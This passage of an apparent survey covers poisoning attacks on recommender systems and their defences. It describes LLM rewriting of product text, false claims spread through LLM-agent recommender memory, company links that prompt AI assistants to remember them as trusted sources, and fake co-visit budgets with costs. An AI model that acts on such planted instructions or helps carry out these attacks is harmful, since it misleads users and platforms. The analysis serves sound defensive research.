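Suppose the attacker wants to demote a popular horror film. The tag "slow" is four times as common among unpopular films and has a similarity of 0.5 to this one, so it scores ln 4 × 0.5 = 0.69. The tag "zombie" fits better, with a similarity of 0.9, but is only 1.5 times as common among unpopular films. It scores ln 1.5 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the attacker would choose "slow".

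Nazary and colleagues used 365 MovieLens users and 3,079 films to measure how often the system retrieved films that users had actually chosen. With one changed tag, this hit rate fell from 32.3% to 30.2% for popular films (62 to 58 hits out of 192) and from 9.1% to 4.5% for unpopular films (six to three out of 66). The attack was supposed to help unpopular films, but their overall presence in the lists also declined. With so few hits, chance could explain much of the change in hit rates.

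When GPT-3.5 first wrote descriptions for all the films, the hit rate for popular films fell much further, from 37.5% to 19.8%. Nazary and colleagues nevertheless call the added descriptions a partial defence, mainly because films of medium popularity held steady or gained. Drawing tags from one pool for the whole catalogue backfired, raising the hit rate for popular films to as much as 43.8%.

Demoting a film is probably easier than promoting one, because a slightly wrong tag can push a film out of a list, whereas an obscure film has to outrank everything above it. The attacker also needs unusual access. Any user may be able to edit tags on a film site, but a seller in a shop cannot normally retag other sellers' products.

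### Rewriting a product's description

A seller can rewrite the seller's own product page, and Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ID-Free Not Risk-Free*, give their attacker only this power, along with a limited number of queries. The attack, TextSimu, makes an unpopular product's text resemble that of popular products:

- It finds the 50 popular products whose text is most similar to the target's and extracts 20 keywords from them.
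- A language model writes several versions of the target's description in the roles of five different people, using the keywords and the most similar popular product as a guide.
- The attacker submits a combined version, checks whether the recommender shows the product more often, and has the language model revise the text in response.

The targets almost never appeared in recommendations before the attack. The table shows the share of users whose top 50 contained them afterwards. Of the four recommenders tested, MoRec relies least on text and Recformer most.

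| Dataset | Users | Recommender | Replacing single words | Best earlier rewriting method | TextSimu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 13,952 | MoRec | 0.04% | 0.87% | 2.81% |
| Beauty | 13,952 | Recformer | 0.12% | 5.88% | 7.42% |
| Office | 640,066 | MoRec | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.88% |
| Office | 640,066 | Recformer | 0.12% | 0.76% | 1.25% |

The hit rate is lower on the larger office dataset, but it corresponds to more people. If the rates apply to all users, a description that succeeds against Recformer reaches about 1,000 people on the beauty data and 8,000 on the office data. Rewriting one description takes the same effort on both datasets, whereas an injection budget set as a share of users would be 46 times as large on the office data.

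However, these results do not show how well the attack works before the model is retrained. Wang, Gao and colleagues define the attack as a change of text under a fixed model, but in their experiments they put the rewritten text into the training data. Most of the effect may still come from the recommender processing the new text as input, rather than from training on it, because the attack adds no interactions to learn from. They did not test this separately. If the attack does need retraining, the attacker must wait a full retraining interval for each round of feedback.

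The seller can also change a product's text when a language model ranks the products directly. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes attacks that add persuasive sentences to a description, such as "This is the most popular choice among customers!" PUDA, from Zhao, Wang and colleagues, rewrites titles to resemble both popular items and less popular ones that the model readily recommends. It combines the new titles with fake histories, so the full attack still depends on training.

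### Planting claims in a recommender's memory

Some experimental recommenders replace the learned numbers for users and items with written notes. In AgentCF, a language model plays the part of each user and each item. After every interaction, it rewrites the notes for both, so a user's notes might mention a new interest in jazz and an album's notes might describe the people who liked it. The system learns through these rewrites instead of weekly retraining, and the model's parameters never change.

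Hao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VirusCascade*, tested whether a false claim can spread through these notes. They put four rare phrases into the notes of one artificial user, ran one round with that user and 100 real users' data from a music dataset, then removed the artificial user and ran four ordinary rounds. About 30 users picked up at least one phrase, and in each later round at least 78% of those still observed had one in their notes. In a comparison run without the artificial user, the phrases appeared 2% of the time.

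The phrases also reached users who had no direct link to the artificial one. A third of the 12 closest users adopted the claim, as did a quarter of the next 25 and 7% of the remaining 63. Recommendations also shifted most for the closest users. The claim spread between users through items, because each user's notes influenced the item's notes, which the next user's model then read.

An outsider could not run this test on a real service, since it begins by writing directly into a user's notes. The attack, VirusCascade, uses only access that a seller could have. The seller edits the target's description to echo themes from popular items and adds a few fake users whose histories link the target to well-connected items. The seller can't see any notes, the model or the model's instructions.

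Across four datasets, the target reached the top 20 for 38.4% of users on average, compared with 19.9% for the strongest rival attack. The candidates that the model ranked always included the target, so the attack did not have to get it through an earlier retrieval stage. As with CopyAttack, interpreting the result therefore requires knowing the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, a random ranking would put the target in the top 20 for 20% of users.

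*Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied how the links between users and items affect this kind of spread, also using AgentCF, with 100 MovieLens users and between 50 and 200 films. False content typically spread quickly at first, then levelled off. When the same users shared fewer films, more of the films' notes ended up with planted misinformation. The attacker controlled a quarter of all users and items from the start and could replace some of the models' instructions, which is far more access than a seller has. The study also counted altered notes instead of recommendations, so its results are weak evidence of how many people would see a promoted film.

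*Visual Inception* (2026) studies planting false memories through images. *The Like Trap* (2026) studies AI agents that browse a social feed, where each post an agent likes influences what the feed shows next. How an agent used its memory of liked posts, for instance whether it preferred similar or varied ones, mattered more than how many it remembered.

Each of these attacks avoids one of the usual obstacles but needs a kind of access that ordinary poisoning does not.

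| Attack | Obstacle it avoids | Access it needs instead | Tested without retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, pollution | Retraining and fake accounts | Write access to each victim's history | Yes |
| Xing and colleagues | The same, and malware | Victims who visit a prepared page, and a service that accepts forged requests | Yes, on live services |
| Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, pollution | The same, and the prepared page | Control of a network that victims use | Yes, on live services |
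| Nazary and colleagues | Retraining and false interactions | Tags on many items | Yes |
| Wang, Gao and colleagues | Fake accounts | The product's own text, plus feedback | No |
| Hao and colleagues | Retraining | The product's own text, plus a few fake users | Yes, but the notes had to update |

### Links that ask an assistant to remember a company

Companies have already tried to plant recommendations in the memory of general AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts written for this purpose, from 31 companies in fields including health, finance and legal services. Many were attached to a "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

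The method resembles the forged requests of 2013, because the instruction reaches the service from the user's own browser and account. The user has to click a link as well as visit a page, and the assistant has to store the instruction. Microsoft did not measure how often that happened. Results varied between assistants and over time, and several behaviours reported earlier in Microsoft's own Copilot no longer worked. All the companies were real businesses, and some could have used ready-made tools advertised as a way to build a "presence in AI memory".

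## Evidence from live services and its distance from laboratory tests

Researchers tested most of the attacks described so far on recommenders they had trained themselves. Tests on live services are rare, partly because they change what real customers see. *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (Yang, Gong and Cai, 2017) reports one of the broadest, in which the researchers promoted and demoted items on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. They poisoned lists such as "People who viewed this also viewed", which appear beside an item and depend mainly on that item rather than on the viewer.

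### How many fake visits a list requires

A co-visitation graph has a point for every item and a line between any two items that someone has visited together, for instance by watching one video after the other in the same browser session. Each point carries the item's total number of visits, w(i), and each line carries the number of shared visits, w(i, j). The recommender divides the shared visits by a function of the two totals:

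similarity(i, j) = w(i, j) ÷ f(w(i), w(j))

YouTube's engineers had published a method in which f is the product w(i) × w(j). Amazon's published method uses the square root of that product, as in the earlier example of the tent and the lantern. Both versions favour items with few visits, so YouTube also excluded videos with views below a threshold.

Suppose an attacker wants a target t to appear beside a video j, which Yang and colleagues call the anchor. The target has to overtake k, the last item visible in the anchor's list. Each fake co-visit adds one to the target's visits, the anchor's visits and their shared visits. With YouTube's formula, the anchor's total cancels out, and the attacker needs m fake co-visits such that:

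(w(j, t) + m) ÷ (w(t) + m) > w(j, k) ÷ w(k)

The anchor must account for a larger share of the target's views than of k's. For example, if k has 2,000 views and shares 20 of them with the anchor, the anchor must account for more than 1% of the target's views. The table uses a threshold of 500 views, as in Yang and colleagues' simulation.

| Target's views | Views shared with the anchor | Fake co-visits to overtake k | Fake co-visits to reach 500 views | Needed |
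|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 1 | 440 | 440 |
| 600 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 504 | 0 | 504 |

The easiest target is a video just above the threshold. A new video needs more visits at first, but once it passes the threshold for one anchor, it has passed it for all the others.

Fake visits at one anchor also raise the target's total views, which reduces its share at every other anchor. If each view of the target counts towards only one anchor, its shares add up to at most 100%, so it cannot enter more than 100 lists that each require 1%. Yang and colleagues leave out this effect because they calculate the number of fake visits needed at each anchor separately, but their attack checks the real lists as it runs and can correct for it.

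### Dividing a limited number of visits

The attacker can afford only so many fake visits and has to choose among thousands of anchors. Yang and colleagues measure the value of an anchor by the chance that a random visitor opens it, estimated as its share of all past visits. The attacker then solves:

maximise the sum of p(j) over the chosen anchors, while the sum of m(j) stays within the budget

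where p(j) is that chance and m(j) is the number of fake co-visits the anchor requires. Say the budget is 100 co-visits. One anchor has 8,000 views and costs 90, another has 5,000 and costs 40, and a third has 4,500 and costs 50. Choosing the second and third gives the target 9,500 views' worth of exposure, compared with 8,000 for the most popular anchor alone. In simulations, this method beat both starting with the most popular items and choosing at random.

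The calculation requires numbers that most attackers don't have, so Yang and colleagues define three levels of knowledge:

- An attacker with high knowledge has the whole graph and the popularity threshold. This would take an insider, or someone who buys data from one.
- With medium knowledge, the attacker sees the recommendation lists and each item's number of visits, as on YouTube. The attacker estimates the threshold from the least popular item in any list and works out an upper limit for the similarity to beat. Fake visits go in gradually and stop once the target appears.
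- With low knowledge, the attacker sees only the lists, as on eBay and Amazon, and estimates visits from public figures such as the number of reviews. If the target enters a list sooner than predicted, the attacker halves the parameters of the estimate. If it fails to appear after the predicted number of visits, the attacker doubles them.

Yang and colleagues compared three attackers with different levels of knowledge on an artificial graph of 100,000 items, with a budget of 5,000 fake co-visits. The best-informed attacker succeeded at every chosen anchor. The attacker who saw only the recommendation lists gained almost a third as much exposure as the best-informed one.

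### Results on five services

For the live test, Yang and colleagues used a single server and spent about a week estimating the missing numbers and three weeks attacking. On YouTube, they limited themselves to about 2,400 fake co-visits every 12 hours, or roughly 100,000 over the three weeks if the limit covered all targets together. The recommendation lists took 24 to 48 hours to change. After each 12-hour period, the program checked the results and replaced anchors that repeatedly failed.

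They promoted 20 YouTube videos, and each appeared beside more than 200 other videos on average. The promoted videos appeared beside more than half of their chosen anchors. If YouTube still used the published formula, the argument about shares above implies that an average anchor would have required less than 0.5% of the target's views, so the attack must have found many lists that were easy to enter.

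The anchors for each target had accumulated more than 600,000 views in total before the attack. Yang and colleagues chose anchors with between 500 and 10,000 views each, many of which may have attracted few new viewers. They did not measure how many people saw or clicked the targets. They also report no comparison with similar pairs of videos that they did not attack. Anchors came from the same category as the target or shared keywords with it, so the target might have started to appear in the recommendations for a few of them even without the attack.

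| Service | Items in the list | Fake co-visits per 12 hours | Result of promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 9 | 2,400 | Beside more than 200 videos per target |
| eBay | 5 | 2,400 | Fewer anchors, and a smaller share of them successful |
| Amazon | 4 | 3,000 | Successful beside some products that rarely sold |
| Yelp | 3 | 3,000 | Beside more than 20 restaurants per target |
| LinkedIn | Not stated | Not stated | In about 15 more people's lists per target |

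eBay gave much more weight to visits from registered users, so the researchers opened ten accounts there. Amazon showed a list based on views only for products with fewer than about five purchases in a certain period. Once a product sold more, a list based on purchases replaced it, and faking purchases would have cost far more. The Amazon results leave out anchors that switched lists during the test. On Yelp, some recommended businesses never moved, possibly because they had paid for their place.

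Demotion took more fake visits than promotion because an attacker can't delete real visits and has to push several other items above the target until it drops off the list.

### Hiding exact view counts

Visible view counts help the attacker, so Yang and colleagues tested showing them only as ranges. Their slides label a video with 3,827 views "3500+" when the ranges are 500 wide and "2000+" when they are 2,000 wide. On the artificial graph, the wider ranges reduced the attack's effect by about 40%, to roughly what an attacker who sees no counts would achieve.

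But the simulated items had between 100 and 20,000 visits, drawn from a distribution in which about 95% of items fall below 2,000. Nearly every item would therefore have shown the same lowest range, which is almost the same as hiding the counts, and honest users would lose that information too. The simulated attacker also picked a random number within each range, whereas a real one could narrow it down using likes, comments or reviews. Hiding counts did not stop the attacks on eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn.

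### A later test with weaker results

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, whose profile pollution test appears above, also tried fake co-visits on four services. They picked one anchor for each target in advance and attacked for a week. "For everyone" means the target appeared in the anchor's list for anonymous visitors. "For the account" means it appeared for the logged-in users who had made the fake visits.

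| Service | For everyone | For the account |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 7 of 100 | 68% on average |
| 360 App Market | 41 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| Taobao | 15 of 50 | 22 of 50 |
| Yelp | 0 of 50 | 2 of 50 |

The two YouTube tests chose their anchor videos differently, which probably explains some of the gap between their results. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues' anchors averaged 2.4 million views, and the seven that worked averaged about 76,000. Yang and colleagues avoided popular videos and could drop any anchor that failed. YouTube may also have improved its detection or changed its recommender between the tests. An attacker who only needs some lists to change can expect results closer to those from 2017, but a seller who wants a place beside one particular bestseller should expect a success rate closer to 7%.

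Interactions that take more effort appeared to work better. Nine accounts liked and commented on both videos in each of 100 other pairs. Afterward, 15 targets appeared in their anchors' lists for all users, and those anchors averaged 3 million views. As in the 2017 test, however, the researchers had no comparison group of untouched pairs and had chosen anchors for their similarity to the targets.

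Nobody appears to have published a comparable live test in 2025 or 2026, and recommenders have changed a great deal in the meantime. Yang and colleagues already doubted whether their method would work on the neural recommender Google described in 2016. YouTube has since launched the generative retrieval described earlier, and feeds that follow each user's behaviour have become more important. According to the European Commission's preliminary findings, TikTok's feed shows more of whatever type of content a user interacts with (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*).

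With these changes, attackers no longer have a simple formula for the number of fake visits they need, or a single public list in which to check the result. But modern sequential and generative models still learn which items people choose one after another. AlignPoison's fake histories place a target item straight after a popular one, which makes them a new form of fake co-visit.

### Documented manipulation

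Fake activity is common on real platforms, but evidence of its effect on recommenders is scarce. The closest thing to an official record of such an effect is *CVE-2023-29218*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. It describes groups of accounts that lowered a target's reputation score in Twitter's recommendation algorithm by unfollowing, muting, blocking and reporting the target together. The entry lists the method as exploited in March and April 2023. Twitter disputed the classification, calling the effect of negative signals a deliberate design choice. The entry doesn't give the size of the change in score or how many fewer people saw the targets' posts.

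*Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack called "Ride Item's Coattails", in which fake clicks link poor products to popular ones. This is essentially Yang and colleagues' attack used to sell goods. Li, Li and colleagues developed ways to detect it and tested them on real e-commerce data. Their results support the view that sellers use the method, but do not measure how many extra recommendations or sales they gain.

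The best-known political case is the first round of Romania's presidential election in November 2024. Citing declassified intelligence documents, Šlerka and Stănoiu (2024) report that more than 25,000 TikTok accounts took part in a campaign for Călin Georgescu, whose support rose from 5% to 23% in three weeks. VIGINUM (2025), the French agency that investigates foreign digital interference, called it a sophisticated campaign to manipulate TikTok's algorithm. Its experts, quoted in Romania Insider's *French institute VIGINUM releases report on digital interference in Romania's presidential elections*, described coordinated accounts that posted large numbers of videos and comments with chosen hashtags and keywords, and influencers who received disguised payments.

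VIGINUM's experts wrote only that the candidate's visibility "seems" to have come from this campaign. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the election over irregularities in the process. VSquare points out that the court's decision and the intelligence report contain no analysis of how the operation affected TikTok's algorithm or the vote. Real viewers may also have watched and shared the videos, which would have raised them in the feed even if nobody had deceived the recommender. Only TikTok could separate these causes, for example by recomputing past feeds without the suspect accounts.

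Later work also does not show how much a feed changed. Democracy Reporting International's *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy* counted TikTok accounts that impersonated candidates or parties during the five weeks before Romania's repeat election in May 2025. Rathenau Instituut's *Scrollend naar de stembus* (2026), written at the request of a Dutch parliamentary committee, describes a plausible mechanism in which hundreds of fake accounts with similar messages make content look popular.

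In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) measured the supply of fake engagement by buying likes, comments, shares, views and followers for 126 of their own posts on seven platforms between September and November 2025. They spent €252 and received about 100,000 fake interactions from 30,011 accounts. The fourth column below divides the price of one account by the share of identified fake accounts that survived five weeks. This is a rough estimate, since accounts sold individually may survive at a different rate from those used by engagement services.

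| Platform | Price of one fake account | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Cost per surviving account | Fake engagement left after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | €0.01 | 22% | €0.01 | 84% |
| X | €0.01 | 82% | €0.07 | 43% |
| TikTok | €0.07 | 4% | €0.08 | 68% or 83% |
| Facebook | €0.09 | 39% | €0.14 | 79% |
| YouTube | €0.07 | 55% | €0.15 | 56% |
| Bluesky | €0.12 | 55% | €0.26 | 100% |
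| VKontakte | €0.72 | 96% | €18 | 70% |

The two TikTok figures come from different parts of the same publication. On VKontakte, a Russian social network, most of the fake engagement remained after the accounts that produced it were gone. If an operator trains a recommender on records of that engagement, deleting an account is not enough to remove its influence.

At the price for TikTok accounts, an injection budget of 50,000 accounts, or 0.05% of a platform with 100 million users, would cost about €3,600. That price doesn't include the harder task of making the accounts behave like customers for long enough to affect recommendations. On average, 76.5% of the engagement ordered arrived within 72 hours, and most of it was still there a month later, so it would outlast most retraining intervals.

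The experiment measured only visible counts and removals, which don't show whether fake likes changed what the platform recommended. A platform can display a fake like but ignore it when ranking posts, or delete the like after the recommender has trained on it. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also found a simpler way to reach people. Advertisements placed from purchased fake accounts brought 206,234 views for €130. An attacker who can buy exposure at that price has little reason to poison a recommender, unless the message would fail an advertising review or needs to look like an ordinary recommendation.

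### Where laboratory tests differ from production

Laboratory datasets are small, and researchers usually filter them. *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025) kept only users and items with at least five interactions, then added fake users equal to 5% of the real ones. Small datasets overstate the threat wherever real data dilute fake data. Filtering can understate it because it removes the new and obscure items that a seller would most like to promote. In a co-visitation recommender, such items also take little effort to promote once they pass any popularity threshold. For a large platform, laboratory tests probably overstate the threat to popular lists and understate the threat to neglected ones.

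Researchers can also retrain the victim whenever they like. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026) builds up fake data over several rounds and reports the result from a recommender trained on all of it. Retraining at will overstates the threat from attacks that need feedback after every round, because an outsider has to wait for that feedback and cannot undo a failed attempt. It also gives little evidence of how long the effect lasts. But a single test after training understates what a patient attacker can do on a service that updates quickly. In Yang and colleagues' study, the lists changed within two days, so an attacker would have had time to correct the attack at least ten times in three weeks.

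Most tests attack one model, but many large services use a chain of models. Suppose fake data get the target item through the retrieval stage for 10% of users, and the ranking stage shows it to 5% of those. Only 0.5% of users then see it, so a test of retrieval alone would overstate exposure by a factor of 20. Taobao's home page had a real barrier of this kind, as the service's own promotions appeared to take priority there. But the same fake interactions may enter the training data of every stage, and a service with many kinds of lists gives an attacker more places to try. Testing one model therefore overstates the threat to a personal feed, but it can miss a list elsewhere on the site that is easier to attack.

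Some tests described earlier rank the target against 100 random items, which exaggerates how many people would see it. The same measure can also understate the gain from a successful attack. In a catalogue of a million items, one ranked 50,000th would already reach the sampled top ten 97% of the time. If fake users moved it to fifth place, its sampled hit rate would rise only to 100%, even though the attack had made an invisible item visible.

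Laboratory tests that leave out abuse controls mostly overstate the threat. The 2025 purchases suggest that the obstacles Mao and colleagues acknowledge, such as registration costs and bot detection, vary greatly between platforms. On X, 82% of fake accounts were removed, so an attacker must buy between five and six for each one that survives. On TikTok, removals increase the number an attacker must buy by only about 4%. Some recent laboratory work includes abuse controls. For example, the 2026 group attack limits how unusual its fake profiles may look and assumes that the platform gives suspicious activity less weight, by an amount the attacker does not know.

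Laboratory attackers nearly always use newly created accounts, whereas the Romanian campaign also paid influencers with real followers. Removing fake accounts does not stop these influencers, and it is reasonable for a recommender to treat their viewers' interactions as genuine.

### Whether to assume a strong attacker

Many researchers give their attacker more knowledge than an outsider would have. Tang and colleagues warn against testing only weak attacks, and this applies to defences too, since a defence that stops attacks based on simple rules could fail against stronger ones. Yang and colleagues include their best-informed attacker for a similar reason, to set an upper limit on the damage. Outsiders can also gain inside knowledge. Twitter published its recommendation code in 2023, and the vulnerability entry refers to that code. An operator who relies on secrecy may have to rebuild a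 defence after an employee leaves or a document becomes public.

However, an operator has limited time and money. Defending against fake profiles optimised with the complete table of interactions requires detecting subtle patterns across users. The documented cases involve bulk accounts, repeated clicks on pairs of items, coordinated blocking and paid influencers. None required a surrogate model or a stolen dataset, and fake accounts sell for a few cents. An operator who prepares mainly for the optimised attack may spend months defending against something that few outsiders could do, as the crawling study argued.

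The documented cases are a biased sample, because investigators find crude campaigns more easily than subtle ones. Still, the attacker to assume depends on the decision. A strong attacker is the right choice for testing a defence, since a defence that stops it will also stop many weaker attackers. But assuming a strong attacker is a poor way to decide which defence to build first, because it ignores how likely and how expensive each attack is. Yang and colleagues' three levels of attacker serve both purposes. In their simulation, an outsider who saw only public lists caused almost a third of the damage an insider could, so protecting the internal data would still have left a substantial part of that damage possible.

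## Defences that raise the attacker's costs, and what they cost the defender

An operator who cannot keep out every fake account can still make an attack slower, more expensive or less likely to work. The survey by Wang and colleagues divides defences into filters that remove fake data before training and training methods that tolerate it. Both begin after the fake data has arrived. An operator can also act earlier by limiting what outsiders can learn about the system and how often they can query it.

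### Showing outsiders less

The easiest step is to stop publishing data that customers don't need. In Yang and colleagues' simulation, hiding exact view counts cut the effect of fake co-visits by about 40%. Hiding who rated what would also keep crawlers from collecting that data, but many services already hide most of it. Zhang and Chen (2023), in *Defense Against Model Extraction Attacks on Recommender Systems*, point out that YouTube and TikTok do not let people look up one another's full histories, and that a review on Amazon doesn't reveal what else the reviewer bought. Where rating pages are still public, closing them would make it harder for shoppers to judge whether a reviewer is genuine.

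Keeping the model's architecture secret helps a little. Zhao and colleagues, who built the LLM4MEA extraction attack, found that copies agreed best with the victim when both had the same architecture. But in Yue and colleagues' work, an attacker who did not know the architecture still reached an average agreement of about 0.6 by training a NARM copy.

Shorter lists offer a better trade-off, because they led to worse copies in Zhao and colleagues' tests and few customers scroll through a hundred items. They would also hamper AlignPoison, which discards an opening if the trigger item doesn't appear in the resulting list. An attacker can compensate for shorter lists by making more queries, so this defence works best when combined with a query limit.

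### Limiting queries

If a shop limited each account to 500 recommendation lists a day, Yue and colleagues' attack on the beauty data, which used 250,000 lists, would take 500 days with one account but only ten with 50. On most of the platforms in the 2025 purchasing experiment, 50 fake accounts cost less than €10. A much lower limit would start to affect customers who scroll for hours, and it would still not stop AlignPoison, which got nearly all of its benefit from 100 queries.

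Blocking suspicious queries is difficult too. Zhang and Chen argue that real users behave so irregularly that an operator can hardly define an abnormal history, and an attacker can change a pattern once the operator has found it.

### Training the recommender to mislead a copy

Zhang and Chen change the lists instead. Their method, Gradient-based Ranking Optimization (GRO), trains the recommender so that anyone who learns from its lists ends up with a poor copy. The operator cannot see the attacker's copy and trains a stand-in, called the student, which uses the same kind of loss as Yue and colleagues' attacker. Each round of training has five steps:

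1. The recommender produces a top-K list for a history.
2. GRO writes the list as a table with a row for each place and a column for each item in the catalogue. Each row has a 1 under the item in that place and 0 everywhere else.
3. GRO multiplies this table by the student's scores, which puts the scores in the order of the list, and computes the student's loss. It can then calculate how the loss would change if any entry in the table grew.
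4. In each row, GRO picks the item whose entry would raise the student's loss the most.
5. An extra penalty pushes the recommender to score that item at least as high as the one now in its place.

In the earlier example of a copy's training loss, the victim's list was A, B, C, and the copy scored A at 2.0, B at 2.2, C at 0.9, D at 0.1, E at 1.0 and F at 0.5. The loss penalised the copy because it scored A below B and scored C too little above F. A lower score in first or third place would increase the loss, so GRO picks D, the item with the lowest score, for both. A higher score in second place would increase it, so GRO keeps B, which already has the highest. Putting D first would raise the first pair's penalty from 0.7 to 2.2 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 2.6.

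D, B, D is not a possible list, and customers may have no interest in D. GRO therefore only nudges the recommender towards it:

swap loss = (1/K) × sum over places i of max(0, f(a_i) − f(b_i) + m)

Here f is the recommender's score, a_i is the item now in place i, b_i is the item GRO picked for that place, and m is a margin. The total loss is the recommender's ordinary loss, plus the student's loss, plus λ times the swap loss. The ordinary loss protects the quality of the recommendations, and λ sets how much of that quality the operator will give up. After training, the operator discards the student.

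Zhang and Chen protected BERT4Rec on three datasets and let an attacker copy it using 3,000 histories and 100-item lists. They compared GRO with shuffling or reversing each list. On both MovieLens datasets, GRO gave users better recommendations than either alternative and left the attacker with the worst copy. On Steam, GRO's recommendations were slightly worse, but shuffling and reversing failed to stop the attacker, whose copies recommended about as well as the protected model or better. Zhang and Chen published these comparisons as charts without exact figures. The best λ ranged from 0.001 on Steam to 1.0 on the larger MovieLens dataset, so an operator has to train several times to tune it.

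The tests measured how well the copy recommends, but not how often it agrees with the victim or whether attacks planned on it transfer, which matter more to someone preparing an attack. GRO also targets one particular training loss. An attacker could instead train on which items a list contains and ignore their order, and Zhang and Chen did not test attackers who adapt.

Zhao and colleagues tried a much simpler defence, replacing a randomly chosen tenth of each list with random items from the catalogue. The table shows agreement@10 for copies of NARM on the beauty data.

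| Attacker's histories | No defence | A tenth replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.626 | 0.356 |
| Yue and colleagues' method | 0.321 | 0.323 |
| LLM4MEA | 0.639 | 0.448 |

The defence had no effect on Yue and colleagues' method, which already produced a poor copy. Zhao and colleagues call the harm to recommendations slight but do not report a measurement. Random replacement removes the item a customer would have chosen from a tenth of the lists that contain it, so the hit rate should fall by roughly 10%, which is more than a slight loss for a shop that earns much of its revenue from recommendations.

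An attacker could also submit the same history three times. If the operator picks new replacements each time, about 97% of the genuine items appear in at least two of the three lists, and hardly any random ones do. This triples the number of queries but removes most of the noise. The operator could respond by always making the same replacements for the same history.

### Accounts and the detection of fake profiles

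Requirements for opening an account directly raise the cost of an attack. If a shop learned only from customers who had spent at least $10, an attacker with 50,000 accounts would have to spend at least $500,000, but the shop would lose everything it learns from people who browse without buying.

Detection raises the attacker's costs indirectly, by removing accounts the attacker has paid for. Its main drawback is false alarms. Suppose a platform has 100 million real accounts and 50,000 fake ones. A detector that catches 90% of the fake accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the real ones would flag 45,000 fake accounts and a million real ones. *SemanticShield* (2025) lists high false-positive rates among the main weaknesses of existing detectors. Even with a 1% false-alarm rate, the older detector tested against AlignPoison caught almost none of the attack's fake users.

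Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026), in *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection*, examined when a graph-based detector fails. They began by training LightGCN, a recommender that links users to the items they have rated and gives each user a vector that depends on those links. They paired real profiles with fake ones and learned a list of weights θ such that

P(the real profile looks more genuine) = logistic(α × θ · (φ(real) − φ(fake)))

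where φ is a profile's vector, α is the model's confidence and the logistic function turns any number into a probability. The detector then scores a new profile as θ · φ.

The table gives its results on MovieLens 1M. AUROC is the chance that a random fake profile looks more suspicious than a random real one, so random guessing gives 0.5. Average precision is roughly the share of flagged accounts that are fake, averaged over strict and loose thresholds.

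| Fake profiles | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Random, average and bandwagon attacks | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| Profiles from a generative network | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| The same, with more varied profiles | 0.942 | 0.423 |
| Copies of real users plus one to three targets | 0.500 | 0.051 |

With an average precision of 0.423, the detector would often flag more genuine profiles than fake ones, despite its AUROC of 0.942. On copied profiles it did no better than chance, and its predicted probabilities were less accurate than in any easier test, so an operator relying on them would have had no warning that the detector was failing.

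The detector failed because LightGCN uses only which items a user has rated, and a copied profile has almost the same items as the original, so it has almost the same links. Swarup and colleagues prove more generally that if fake profiles differ from real ones only in ways a representation ignores, no detector that uses only that representation can find them. Better training cannot restore the lost information. The failure was only partial on Amazon musical instruments and mildest on CiaoDVD, a film-review dataset.

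A much simpler check did find the copies. For each profile, it looks for the other profile with the greatest overlap:

overlap = items in both profiles ÷ items in either profile

A fake user who copies 100 films and adds two has an overlap of 100 ÷ 102 = 0.98 with the original. This overlap check reached an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.97 across three datasets, but an average precision of only 0.50 to 0.57. Precision is probably low because the original and the copy have the same overlap with each other, so the check flags a real customer along with each fake one. The dates of the interactions might separate them. An attacker who copies profiles from a different service, as CopyAttack does, would leave no original for the check to find.

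Swarup and colleagues' detector also learned from labelled examples of fake profiles. Without labels, their method reached an AUROC of only about 0.61. Cheng and colleagues note that defence research depends on data containing known fake users, which production systems seldom have. Feng and colleagues find that existing methods rarely deal with real unlabelled data.

Newer detectors use language models to supply some of the missing knowledge. *SemanticShield* checks whether the items in a profile make sense together, which detectors based only on behaviour do not do. *LoRec* (2024) uses a language model to estimate how likely each user is to be fake, combines this with what the recommender has learned, and gives suspicious users less weight in training. At a weight of 0.2, for example, 60 fake users count as 12, and a real customer wrongly suspected keeps some influence, so mistakes do less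 harm.

Other detectors inspect the items instead of the users. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* describes P-Scanner, which is trained on many artificially poisoned item titles to detect abnormal ones. Earlier detectors mostly looked for unnatural strings such as "Hat_5v", so *GuardAgent* (2026) was designed to detect fluent promotional rewriting and hidden instructions. It updates its rules as attacks change.

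| Defence | Attacker it assumes |
|---|---|
| Swarup and colleagues | Creates fake users with generated or copied profiles |
| *SemanticShield* | Creates fake users whose items do not fit together |
| *LoRec* | Creates fake users, possibly by an unfamiliar method |
| P-Scanner | Changes item titles |
| *GuardAgent* | Rewrites item text so that it reads naturally |

A defence built for one of these attackers may do nothing against another. *VENOMREC* (2026) promotes clothing by changing the items' content. A filter that examined users' histories left the targets' exposure score in the top 20 almost unchanged (0.7174 with the filter, 0.7170 without). Two text filters did better, but even in its best test, the stronger one lowered the score only from 0.732 to 0.636.

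### Waiting before using new data

An operator can keep interactions from new accounts out of training until it has had time to check the accounts. How much this helps depends on how many fake accounts the checks catch in that time. Five weeks after the 2025 purchases, X had removed 82% of the identified fake accounts and TikTok had removed 4%. A five-week delay would therefore have kept most of the fake activity on X out of training, but very little of that on TikTok.

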